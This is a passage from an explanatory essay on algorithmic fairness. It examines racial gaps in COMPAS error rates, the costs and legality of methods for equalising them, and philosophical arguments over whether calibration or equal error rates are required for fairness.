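Camp also proved a minimum size for the gaps. At any threshold, either the ratio of false negative rates is at least as large as the ratio of base rates, or the ratio of false positive rates is at least as large as the ratio of the shares without the outcome. In Broward these minimums are 1.3 and 1.25, and the actual ratios were 1.7 and 1.9. Exceeding the minimums is not a sign of bias, because the ratios also exceed them in the invented example, where the scores are correct for everyone. There the minimums are 1.25 and 1.2, and the actual ratios are 1.7 and 1.8. Camp warns against using the results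 to set an expected range for the gaps.

The same property supports a test for unequal thresholds. Gaebler and Goel proved that, when the property holds, a group must face a higher threshold if decision-makers select its members less often and those selected have the outcome more often. The test would therefore show that COMPAS held white defendants to a higher threshold if it flagged them less often than Black defendants and those it flagged were rearrested more often. In Broward, COMPAS did flag white defendants less often, but those it flagged were also rearrested slightly less often, so the test is inconclusive. In 2.8 million police stops in California, both conditions were met, and Gaebler and Goel found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

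### How much of a gap base rates explain

Since some gap is unavoidable, an audit is more useful if it estimates how much of the gap the base rates explain. One way to do this with the formula is to keep the Black PPV of 63 percent and FNR of 28 percent, but replace the Black base rate of 51 percent with the white one of 39 percent. The false positive rate then falls from 45 to 27 percent. By this calculation, base rates explain about 17 of the 21 percentage points between the Black and white rates and leave 4 unexplained. With Barenstein's corrected data, the result is 26 percent, which leaves between 2 and 3 points unexplained.

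The share of the racial gap in false positive rates that base rates explain depends on which group's figures the calculation starts from, and even more on what it holds fixed. Putting the Black base rate into the white figures raises the white false positive rate from 23 to 38 percent and leaves nearly 7 points of the gap unexplained.

| What stays as it was for Black defendants | What changes to the white value | Resulting false positive rate | Gap left to the white rate |
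|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged among people with and without a new arrest | Base rate | 45% | 21 points |
| PPV and FNR | Base rate | 27% | 4 points |
| Rearrest rate among flagged and unflagged people | Share flagged | 23% | None |

Base rates explain none of the gap in the top row and most of it in the middle row. In the bottom row, the difference in how many people COMPAS flagged explains the whole gap. Each calculation describes a different hypothetical population, and the published tables cannot show which comparison is right.

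*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) says the choice depends on how the data came about. Some predictions use symptoms of an outcome that already exists. For example, a laboratory test for an infection may detect the same share of infected people however common the infection is. If two groups differ only in the share of people infected, the error rates should be equal and the PPVs should differ, as in the top row. A gap in error rates would need another explanation.

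Other predictions use facts that come before the outcome, such as age and criminal record. If people with the same facts have the same chance of the outcome in both groups, and the groups differ only in how common those facts are, then even the best possible model will have unequal error rates. The bottom row is closer to this case, which seems to describe risk scores better. But this case assumes that people with the same age and record are equally likely to be rearrested whatever their race, and unequal policing would make that false.

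The middle row, calculated from Chouldechova's formula, fits neither case. When a group's base rate is lower because it has fewer high-risk people, its false negative rate is normally higher, and the calculation doesn't allow for that. In the invented example, putting group B's base rate into group A's figures lowers the false positive rate from 30 to 20 percent, but group B's actual rate is 17 percent. That leaves 3 points "unexplained" even though the scores were correct and the threshold was the same for both groups. The 4 points left over in Broward are therefore weak evidence of a fault in COMPAS.

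Pfohl and colleagues propose a more general method. The auditor picks a variable that might explain the gap, such as criminal record or the score itself, and reweights the whole population so that the variable has the same distribution as in one group. If the tool performs the same in the reweighted population as in that group, the variable accounts for the gap. They tested the method on simulated data and on census data about income and health insurance, not on risk scores for defendants.

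Chouldechova had already tried something similar with regression. Among Broward defendants with no new arrest, the odds of being flagged were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and type of charge reduced the ratio to 1.7. These factors account for a large part of the gap, but the analysis, like ProPublica's regression, can't show what causes the rest.

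A gap in error rates may still result from discrimination even when the distribution of scores explains it. Pfohl and colleagues caution that a badly fitted model can pass their test, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes how someone could exploit this. Suppose Black loan applicants tend to live in postcodes with high default rates, and within each postcode Black and white applicants default equally often. A bank that wants to turn Black applicants away can score everyone by postcode alone and ignore their income and credit history. Its scores are calibrated, and their distribution fully explains the gap in error rates, yet the bank refuses many Black applicants it could have identified as likely to repay. To detect this, an auditor would have to check whether facts the bank left out predict repayment among people with the same score.

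## Ways to equalise error rates and what they cost

When base rates differ between groups, a calibrated score with one threshold generally produces unequal error rates, so a court that wants equal rates has to change whom it flags. It can cancel some flags at random, set a separate threshold for each group, or use a model trained to make errors at equal rates. Each method trades one kind of error for another, and most require the court to consider the defendant's race.

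### Random changes and separate thresholds

In the published Broward tables, COMPAS flagged 2,174 Black defendants, of whom 805 had no new arrest. Cancelling 48 percent of all these flags at random would have lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants from 45 to 23 percent, the same as for white defendants. Because the cancellations would have been random, they would have removed about 653 correct flags along with 384 wrong ones. The false negative rate for Black defendants would have risen from 28 to 62 percent, compared with 48 percent for white defendants.

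A higher threshold for Black defendants can remove as many wrong flags as the lottery while losing fewer correct ones, because it cancels the flags most likely to be wrong. In the tables by Flores and colleagues, 56 percent of Black defendants with medium scores had a new arrest, compared with 75 percent of those with high scores. Cancelling medium flags therefore loses about 1.3 correct flags for each wrong one removed. The lottery loses 1.7 because it also cancels high flags, and each wrong flag removed from that group loses three correct ones. If the county had taken all 384 wrong flags from people with medium scores, it would have lost about 490 correct flags, and the false negative rate would have been about 54 percent. Cancelling scores of 5 before scores of 7 should lose slightly fewer correct flags still.

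Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, proved that for any accurate estimate of risk, the best rule with equal false positive rates sets a risk threshold for each group. Suppose a rule detains some lower-risk members of a group and releases some higher-risk ones. The court can instead release the lower-risk people and detain a larger number of higher-risk people, without detaining any more people who would have committed no violent crime. The false positive rate stays the same, and the court detains more of the people who would have committed a violent crime.

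Equalising both error rates usually means changing decisions in both groups. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro worked out how to do this with the least loss. A court that has only the flags, not the scores, would cancel some at random in one group and add some at random in the other. In Broward, the court would cancel 15 percent of Black defendants' flags and flag 19 percent of the white defendants whom COMPAS had rated low risk.

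| | Black FPR | Black FNR | White FPR | White FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published COMPAS flags | 45% | 28% | 23% | 48% |
| Cancel 48% of Black defendants' flags at random | 23% | 62% | 23% | 48% |
| Cancel only medium-score flags | 23% | about 54% | 23% | 48% |
| Cancel some Black flags and add some white ones | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |

Error rates are equal in the last row, but the total number of errors rises by about 210, and the number of white defendants wrongly flagged rises from 349 to about 570. Flags would also be less accurate for white defendants, since 51 percent of those flagged would have a new arrest, compared with 63 percent of flagged Black defendants.

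A court that has the scores can do better by working out both error rates at every possible threshold for each group, then looking for a threshold in each group that gives the same two rates. Often no useful pair exists. The court then uses two thresholds for a group, flagging everyone above the upper one, nobody below the lower one and a random share of the people in between. At any given false positive rate, the tool can perform only as well as it does for the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the decision-maker now bears the consequences of poor predictions and has a reason to gather better data.

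The random step also causes problems. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) gives the example of a loan applicant in the middle range who asks the bank to run the model again until it approves the loan. If everyone did this, the lottery would turn into a single lower threshold and the error rates would be unequal again. A court could prevent this by allowing only one draw, but it would still have to tell a defendant that chance had decided the outcome. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) adds that the method ignores differences among scores that fall between the two thresholds, even if those scores are accurate. The method may also offer members of one group odds that members of the other cannot get.

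Equalising error rates can remove a score's reliance on race or introduce it. Hardt and colleagues constructed two hypothetical cases with identical statistics. In one, the score relies partly on a stand-in for race, such as the language a person speaks at home, and the correction removes that stand-in. In the other, the score uses only something like income, which directly affects the outcome, and the correction has to adjust people's scores by race. An auditor who has only each person's score, outcome and race cannot tell which case applies.

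### Constraints during training

A developer can instead build the requirement for similar error rates into the model's training. Training normally sets the weights given to facts such as age and prior arrests so that predictions are as accurate as possible. The developer can add a constraint that allows only weights that keep the groups' error rates close, or a penalty that grows with the gap between those rates. By setting the size of the penalty, the developer can choose how much accuracy to give up.

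Equalising error rates during training requires data on each person's race, but the model can then score defendants without it. If race is left out of the scoring, the model can narrow the gap in error rates only through facts that correlate with race. If it gives less weight to prior arrests, for example, white defendants with long records also get lower scores, and Black defendants with short records benefit little.

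*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) compared a training constraint with Hardt and colleagues' method on the COMPAS data. Both methods equalised the error rates but lost calibration. A judge who knew this would have a reason to interpret the same score differently for Black and white defendants, which calibration is supposed to prevent.

### Keeping the score calibrated

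Pleiss and colleagues also asked whether a tool could stay calibrated and equalise just one kind of error. They worked with scores instead of flags, so they defined the false positive rate as the average score among people without the outcome. Their method deliberately makes predictions worse for the group with the lower rate by replacing the scores of a random share of its members with the group's base rate. The scores remain calibrated because a random sample of the group has the outcome at the base rate. The replacement raises the group's false positive rate until it matches the other group's.

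Withholding information by coin toss makes the tool worse for one group and no better for the other. Pleiss and colleagues proved that if nobody can improve the original predictions, no other method can meet both requirements with fewer errors. They expect most practitioners to object to the coin toss, especially in criminal justice.

With COMPAS, even this was impossible. In the earlier example of a calibrated score with Broward's base rates, people without a new arrest in the group with the higher base rate had an average score of 0.42. Even if the method withholds every white defendant's score and reports the white base rate instead, their average is only 0.39, which is still too low to match. Pleiss and colleagues found the same obstacle in their data, where matching the false positive rates would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than no information.

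Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid the conflict by requiring a calibrated score and flags with equal error rates, but not matching average scores. They proved that flags can come from a calibrated score with a single cutoff only if, in each group, the outcome rate is at least the cutoff among flagged people and below the cutoff among unflagged people. With a cutoff of 54 percent, for example, at least 54 percent of flagged people in each group must have a new arrest.

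The equal rates of 38 percent in the table above fail this test because only 51 percent of flagged white defendants would have a new arrest. With the published white base rate, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of at least 1.8 to pass. COMPAS had a ratio of only 1.6 for Black defendants at ProPublica's threshold, so passing with equal error rates would require more selective flags.

Reich and Vijaykumar's procedure first finds the best pair of error rates that passes the test. It then moves people between score levels, partly at random, changing the scores as little as possible while keeping them calibrated. On the Broward data, with a cutoff of 54 percent, the procedure eliminated the racial gap in error rates and preserved calibration.

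The result does not contradict the impossibility theorems, because flagged people in the two groups still have new arrests at different rates. The court also no longer makes the decisions that the best available predictions would support. Error rates are equal only at the chosen cutoff. The procedure can cover a range of cutoffs, but this narrows the error rates it can achieve and makes the scores less accurate. It processes each group separately, so it requires each defendant's race.

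### How much public safety equal error rates cost

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated how fairness requirements would affect violent crime, using data on 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward. They trained a new model to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years from the defendant's age, sex, prior convictions and COMPAS violence score, but not race. They assumed that a court would detain 30 percent of defendants, roughly the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk for violence. For each fairness requirement, they looked for the thresholds that would prevent as much violent crime as possible, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets.

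A single threshold would have detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people with no new violent arrest, it would have detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants. The table compares this rule with three that use different thresholds.

| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
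|---|---|---|
| Same share of each group detained | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Same share detained among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

If a court detained 300 of every 1,000 defendants and equalised false positive rates, about 42 of those detained would be people it would have released under a single risk threshold. It would release the same number of higher-risk people in their place, and released defendants would commit about 7% more violent crimes than under the single threshold.

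Whether that is a large sacrifice depends on what the court gains and how many crimes there were to begin with. The calculation treats all violent crimes as equally serious and all detentions as equally harmful, although Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that detaining the only carer of young children does more harm than detaining someone without dependants. It also leaves out long-term effects and uses arrests to measure crime. The estimate dates from 2017 and covers one county, so it is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of its size elsewhere.

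A court could narrow the gap in error rates instead of eliminating it. The first changes would swap people just above one group's threshold with people just below the other's, who have almost the same risk, so performance would fall very little. Each further reduction in the gap would lower performance more, because the people swapped would differ more in risk. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) studies the full range of these compromises, which economists call a Pareto frontier. It consists of the rules under which a decision-maker cannot do better on one aim without doing worse on the other.

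### Whether the cost is overstated

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that such estimates overstate the cost because they treat a new arrest as a new crime. To support this, they try to measure how much race itself affects COMPAS scores, using 60,789 scores from Broward.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai compared Black people's scores with those of similar people in other groups in three ways. The first method gives some people more weight, so that both groups have the same mix of ages and other characteristics. The second pairs each Black person with a similar person from another group and discards people without a match. The third, called a causal forest, repeatedly divides the data into small sets of similar people and compares scores within each set. The estimates range from 0.12 to 0.19, which they interpret to mean that race raised Black people's scores by 12 to 19 percent.

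This interpretation assumes that the comparison accounts for every other difference that affects the score. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, but their table of variables does not include the number of prior offences. It lists sex, birth year, marital status, legal and custody status, and a recommended supervision level that may itself depend on the score. If Black defendants had more prior arrests on average, the estimated effect of race would include the effect of those arrests. The estimates therefore do not show that race caused the higher scores.

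Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that AI increases the bias in its training data. Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high COMPAS score, but 2.7 times as likely to receive a high-risk prediction from a model trained on those scores. This increase may be due more to the use of yes-or-no predictions than to COMPAS. If 60 of 100 people with the same characteristics have high scores, a model that predicts the more likely label will label all 100 high risk. This widens the gap between groups with more high scores and groups with fewer. The result does not show that COMPAS exaggerated racial differences in the arrest records.

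They then trained models with fairness constraints. When a model had to label equal shares of each group high risk, its accuracy for Black people fell from 76 to 53 percent. Requiring equal error rates lowered it less, from 74 to 69 percent. They also published counts that compare the predictions with actual new arrests. They call a low-risk prediction "positive" in their tables, so the table below gives the results for the equal-error constraint in the usual terms.

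| | Black, no constraint | Black, constraint | Others, no constraint | Others, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 27% (96 of 359) | 8% (27 of 359) | 10% (45 of 444) | 3% (12 of 444) |
| False negative rate | 24% (62 of 262) | 51% (133 of 262) | 50% (89 of 179) | 72% (128 of 179) |

The constraint reduced wrong flags from 141 to 39 and increased missed rearrests from 151 to 261. The total number of errors barely changed, and the error rates remained unequal. A higher threshold for everyone would have had a similar effect.

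Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the additional misses do not necessarily harm society, because the arrests are biased. This is reasonable if the arrests were mistaken or for trivial offences, such as driving with an expired licence, which ProPublica's definition of a new arrest included. It is weaker if the person did commit a serious offence, because the harm to the victim is the same however many other offenders escape arrest.

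A better version of the argument is that if white offenders escape arrest more often, their scores understate their risk compared with Black defendants' scores. A court that released some Black defendants and detained white defendants with slightly lower scores might then prevent just as much crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could correct too much or too little, and they suggest that it does not reduce safety if the correction is no larger than the bias in arrests. They compare their estimates with an 11 percent racial gap in pretrial detention from another study, but a gap in detention does not measure bias in arrests. Fogliato and colleagues analysed data from 16 states, which suggest that Black offenders escape arrest more often for robbery and assault. If so, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who used arrest for a violent crime as their outcome, may have underestimated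 the loss of safety.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they know of no evidence that Black people offend at a significantly higher rate. For violence, they overlook the victims' reports that Beck analysed.

It also overlooks homicide deaths, which do not depend on arrests either. About 11,060 of the 19,800 people killed in 2023 were Black. If Black people had committed homicides in proportion to their share of the population, about 14 percent, they would have killed about 2,800 people. People of other races would then have killed at least 8,300 of the Black victims, or three in four. That is very unlikely, because killers tend to kill people they know or live near.

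Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research that found no higher rate of violence among Black people after controlling for factors such as socioeconomic conditions and neighbourhood crime. This research may help to explain a difference in rates, but it does not show that the rates are equal. They also write that Black people are convicted of violence at a lower rate than they are arrested for it, citing a 39 percent share of violent felony convictions in 2006. That share is no lower than the 36 percent of arrests for serious violence that Beck reports for 2018, although the two sources treat Hispanic people differently.

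### Race-specific thresholds in US law

Under race-specific thresholds, a court could release a Black defendant and detain a white defendant with the same risk. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect that this would trigger *strict scrutiny*, the most demanding standard US courts apply under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. The government would have to show that it had a compelling reason to classify people by race and that the rule was narrowly tailored to that purpose. This would be difficult if the government could reduce the harm of wrong flags without using race. Any method that processes scores separately by race, such as a lottery for one group's flags, would probably face the same objection.

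Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think the law is more permissive. They rely on the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argues that using race to decide which other facts a model should consider is not necessarily unlawful. Her argument would support a training constraint more than a separate threshold, because the court would apply the same finished model to everyone. They also argue that a constraint is not affirmative action if it only removes bias the model added. That distinction matters more since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023, but the argument depends on their finding that models add bias.

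In employment, housing and lending, federal statutes can prohibit a neutral practice that disproportionately harms one group without sufficient justification. Those statutes do not cover bail decisions, and a defendant who challenges unequal error rates under the Equal Protection Clause must generally prove discriminatory intent. A race-blind tool with unequal error rates is therefore easier to defend in court than a tool that uses race to equalise them.

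### Options that keep one threshold

More accurate predictions can reduce errors in both groups without using different thresholds. Reich and Vijaykumar illustrate this with a survey of whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. Using all of the more than 1,800 available facts, a lender would approve 80 percent of reliable payers with more education and 66 percent of those with less. Without the sensitive facts, it would approve only 60 and 52 percent. The gap would be narrower, but fewer reliable payers in both groups would get loans.

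*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) proposes collecting more information about the people or groups for whom predictions are poor, and reports better results than randomly changing decisions. In criminal justice, the gains may be small unless agencies can find useful new information. When Corbett-Davies and colleagues retrained a model on the Broward data, the chance that it ranked a person with a new violent arrest above a person without one rose only from 73 to 75 percent. Adding race did not improve the ranking.

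Developers can also compare models before choosing one. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by Emily Black and colleagues which found that there are nearly always several equally accurate models for a given task, and that some have smaller disparities than others. Choosing a model with smaller disparities from this group does not reduce accuracy, but it cannot remove the part of the gap that comes from different base rates.

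Changing the outcome a score predicts can reduce label bias, for example by leaving out drug arrests, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest. But a less biased outcome does not necessarily make error rates more equal. In ProPublica's data, the ratio of Black to white base rates was higher for violent arrests than for all arrests, and the false positive rates were about as unequal for violent arrests as for all arrests.

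A court can also make a wrong flag less harmful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest community supervision instead of jail, or social services that help people avoid reoffending. They cite a randomised trial in Philadelphia in which the probation and parole department used a risk tool to reduce the burden of supervision without a significant increase in reoffending. If a flag leads to something defendants want, such as a place on a treatment programme, the false negative rate becomes the main concern, because false negatives are people who might have benefited but were not offered it. COMPAS had a higher false negative rate for white defendants than for Black defendants.

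## Whether unequal error rates are unfair

Equalising error rates usually means making more mistakes overall or treating people with the same risk differently. Neither is worth accepting unless the unequal rates are unfair. Philosophers and legal scholars have argued about whether they are since ProPublica's audit, mostly without disputing its finding that false positive rates differed by race.

### The burden of mistaken flags

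The simplest argument that unequal error rates are unfair has three premises. People who will not be arrested again have done nothing to deserve a flag, they should all run the same risk of being flagged by mistake, and the false positive rate measures that risk. If all three are true, the use of COMPAS wronged Black defendants who had no new arrest, because their risk was nearly twice that of white defendants who had none.

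Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a more careful version, starting from the difference between believing something and acting on it. A doctor who thinks a baby almost certainly does not have rabies may still recommend injections, because untreated rabies is fatal. A juror who is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill should acquit him in a criminal trial but hold him liable in a civil one, where the two kinds of mistake are about equally bad. A calibrated score helps a judge decide what to believe about a defendant, but fair treatment also depends on how the judge weighs one kind of mistake against the other.

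Hellman argues that a legal standard can be a required level of confidence or a ratio between errors, such as Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. A court would be discriminating if it needed less confidence to convict Black defendants or accepted a different ratio of errors for them. Hellman therefore divides the false positive rate by the false negative rate for each group and compares the results. In Broward, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants.

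Even so, Hellman treats such a gap as a reason to investigate rather than proof of unfairness, because groups with different distributions of risk can have different ratios even under a single standard. Police may arrest one group more readily, which would make the base rates wrong. Or the base rates may be right but result from earlier mistreatment. Suppose people who were abused as children reoffend more often. A parole board that counts the abuse against them predicts accurately, but it uses one injustice as grounds for imposing another burden, which Hellman calls *compounding injustice*.

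The legal scholar Aziz Huq would also consider crime victims. Much violence takes place within racial groups, so a tool that misses fewer dangerous people may benefit Black residents as a whole. Hellman replies with the example of an exam that gives low grades to many well-prepared men. Those grades help unprepared men who compete for the same jobs, but that does not make the exam fair to the men who took it. The example shows that fairness among the people scored is a separate question, but it doesn't rule out considering victims when a court decides what to do.

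### Whose risk the false positive rate measures

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) disputes the premise that the false positive rate measures anyone's risk of a mistake. In Long's example, a teacher grades papers from two sections of a course, and every paper deserves either an A or a B.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Papers that deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
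| Bs the teacher gives | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given by mistake | 2 | 4 |
| Mistakes as a share of Bs given | 20% | 20% |
| Mistakes as a share of papers that deserve an A | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, wrote an A paper and got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in section 1. Long thinks the complaint fails, because the teacher would have graded his paper in the same way in either section. The general argument has three steps:

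1. A higher false positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to wish they had belonged to the other group.
2. If an inequality gives them no such reason, it gives them no complaint about the procedure.
3. If nobody has a complaint based on the inequality, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

Step 1 depends on what Filbert holds fixed when he imagines changing sections. If his paper stays exactly the same, so does his grade. But if the teacher looks only at the papers, these figures mean that the A papers in section 2 look more like B papers than the A papers in section 1 do. A typical student with an A paper therefore does better in section 1.

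The choice matters more for defendants, because race can affect the record. A Black defendant might have had fewer arrests for the same conduct if they had been white. Long could answer that this is a complaint about policing or society, not about the procedure that turns a record into a score. That answer defends the narrow claim about procedure, but a court would still have good reason to distrust the record.

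For Long, fairness depends on whether the threshold reflects the harm that mistakes do. Let TP, FP, TN and FN stand for the value of a true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative. On a simple expected-value model, a court should detain someone whose chance of a new arrest is above

(TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN)

If correct decisions have a value of 0, a needless detention −2 and a missed rearrest −1, the threshold for detaining someone is a 2/3, or 67 percent, chance of rearrest. If needless detention does more harm to one group, say −3, that group's threshold rises to 75 percent. Long accepts different thresholds for this reason, and thinks pretrial detention may well be worse for Black defendants and their communities. But the formula does not include base rates, so Long sees no reason to change a threshold because of them.

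Long also asks what equal error rates would require if a county gave cash to high-risk people instead of detaining them. To equalise false positive rates, the county would have to set a higher threshold for Black defendants and refuse some of them money that white defendants with the same risk received. Equalising false negative rates would also favour white defendants, because COMPAS more often missed those who reoffended. A supporter of equal error rates could accept this result, but could not then defend the principle as a protection for the disadvantaged group.

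### Coins and rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) looks for a perfectly fair algorithm and checks which fairness criteria it fails. In his example, each person is randomly given a coin and assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The algorithm uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms.

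Room A happens to hold 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B holds 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, Hedden assumes that the coins land heads in exactly the proportions on their labels.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% (10 of 20) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| False positive rate | 30% (3 of 10) | 40% (4 of 10) |
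| False negative rate | 10% (1 of 10) | 40% (4 of 10) |
| Positive predictive value | 75% (9 of 12) | 60% (6 of 10) |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% (4 of 20) | 40% (8 of 20) |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% (12 of 20) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coin lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria, and this algorithm fails all of them except calibration. The algorithm treats nobody worse because of their room, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair and concludes that the ten criteria it fails are not necessary for fairness. The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there have a probability of heads closer to 0.5, which makes them harder to predict. The two rooms have equal base rates, so a difference in base rates cannot explain the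 gaps in error rates.

One objection is that nothing depends on these predictions. Hedden answers that people could win or lose money on them without making the algorithm unfair. A more serious objection is that race, unlike a room, affects both people's records and their behaviour. Hedden agrees, but correctly points out that one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is always necessary. However, someone could still hold that equal error rates are necessary when membership of a group shapes people's records. The coin example cannot refute this narrower principle, and neither can Hedden's version with borrowers or defendants, because it still assigns them to rooms at random.

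A reply to Hedden, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, is based on a difference between people and coins. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads. Defendants have no such label, so the developers of a risk score estimate a defendant's risk from what happened to other people with similar records. They have to choose which facts make people similar, and that choice can favour one group.

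### A hiring committee that treats men and women alike

If Hedden is right, calibration is the only one of the eleven criteria that might be necessary for fairness. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that it is not necessary either. In the paper's example, 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past discrimination kept women from gaining experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. The hiring committee correctly judges 90 percent of qualified applicants and 90 percent of unqualified applicants of each sex.

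| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 180 | 20 |
| Judged qualified | 194 | 66 |
| Judged qualified and are | 162 | 18 |
| Share of positive verdicts that are correct | 84% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |

The error rates are equal, but a favourable verdict is far less reliable for a woman, so the verdicts are not calibrated. An experiment that sent the committee identical applications under male and female names would find no bias, and Lippert-Rasmussen expects most people to agree that there is none. The committee could calibrate its verdicts only by taking sex into account, for example by holding women to a stricter standard.

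This creates a conflict between the claims that a lack of calibration is not unfair in hiring, that it is unfair in sentencing, and that hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect. Lippert-Rasmussen tentatively rejects the claim about sentencing, and *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) repeats this position. Long's own argument helps support this position. An unqualified man has a 10 percent chance of a favourable verdict and would have the same chance if he were a woman, so by Long's reasoning he has no complaint.

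The claim that hiring and sentencing are alike is easier to attack. Lippert-Rasmussen considers four possible differences: whether a computer decides, whether the decision harms or benefits people, whether the evidence is individual, and whether the state is responsible. His list omits the distinction Pfohl and colleagues draw between detecting something that already exists, such as a qualification, and predicting something that has yet to happen, such as an arrest. Treating people with the same evidence alike tends to equalise error rates in hiring and reliability in sentencing, so both examples may support that same rule. If so, calibration is not always necessary, but the hiring example gives a court no reason to adjust COMPAS. Lippert-Rasmussen does not claim that such an adjustment would be justified overall, since preventing crime also matters.

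### What calibration leaves out

Hedden defends calibration by arguing that without it, a score would be different evidence about members of different groups. Hu (2024) replies in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that everyone belongs to many groups. In Hu's example, a tool gives a score of 8 to equal numbers of people in eight groups defined by race, age and sex. One of them is Emily, a white 20-year-old woman.

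| Group that includes Emily | Share with the outcome among people who score 8 |
|---|---|
| White people | 80% |
| 20-year-olds | 80% |
| Women | 67.5% |
| White women aged 20 | 70% |

The tool is calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, and calibration by race cannot determine which of these figures is right for Emily. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Developers can require calibration in many overlapping groups, which is called multicalibration. But only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group, because one possible group is the people the tool gets wrong.

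A defender of calibration can make a weaker claim, about group averages rather than individuals. Hu argues against that too, but averages still matter when a court applies the same threshold to everyone. In Long's example, a score of 8 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60 percent for Black defendants. A judge who detains everyone with an 8 needlessly detains 20 percent of those white defendants and 40 percent of those Black defendants. Calibration by race prevents this disparity, though it cannot establish Emily's true risk.

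It does not rule out redlining. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes a bank that redlines by scoring applicants by postcode and ignoring their incomes. The same thing can happen in a court without any intent to discriminate. Hellman suggests that unstable housing might predict rearrest for white people but not for Black people. Suppose a court flags anyone with a score of 50 percent or more, and its tool uses a fact that separates low-risk from high-risk people in group B but omits the different fact that would do so in group A.

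| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 20% chance of a new arrest | 50 | 50 |
| People with an 80% chance | 50 | 50 |
| Scores the tool gives | 50% to everyone | 20% or 80% |
| People flagged | 100 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 100% (50 of 50) | 20% (10 of 50) |

The tool is calibrated because each score matches the share of people with that score who are arrested again. But it also flags 50 low-risk people in group A whom a better tool would not have flagged. This problem shows up in the gap in false positive rates but not in a calibration check.

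This pattern resembles Hedden's rooms, where the base rates were also equal and one group's scores were bunched near 50 percent. But here the designers left out information that could have improved the predictions, whereas there was none to add about Hedden's coins. An auditor therefore has to check whether any available fact would separate people with the same score. Long and Hedden both accept that calibration is not enough for fairness. Long notes that a group could object to a calibrated procedure if someone chose it to make that group worse off.

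### Base rate tracking

Benjamin Eva proposed another criterion, *base rate tracking*, in 2022. It requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same in every group. If one group's base rate is 10 points higher than another's, its average score should also be 10 points higher.

The criterion can reveal a fault that the weaker form of calibration misses. Suppose that half of the people at every score have the outcome, in both groups. In group A, 90 percent of people score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. In group B, 10 percent score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1. The scores meet the weaker form of calibration because people with the same score have the outcome equally often in both groups. The average score is nevertheless 0.82 in group A and 0.18 in group B, even though both groups have a base rate of 50 percent.

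Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, show that the stricter form of calibration, in which 30 percent of people with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, guarantees base rate tracking, but base rate tracking does not guarantee calibration. If two groups have base rates of 2/3 and 1/3, and everyone in the first group scores 5/6 while everyone in the second scores 1/2, the scores track the base rates because both pairs differ by 1/3. They are not calibrated, because each score is 1/6 too high.

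Stewart and colleagues prove that base rate tracking is incompatible with error rate balance, even though it is a weaker condition than strict calibration. Their proof uses average scores in place of flags. Let p be a group's base rate, a the average score of people without the outcome, and b the average amount by which the scores of people with the outcome fall short of 1.

1. The group's average score is (1 − p) × a + p × (1 − b).
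2. Subtracting p gives the difference between the average score and the base rate, which simplifies to a − p × (a + b).
3. Base rate tracking requires this difference to be equal in both groups, and error rate balance requires a and b to be equal.
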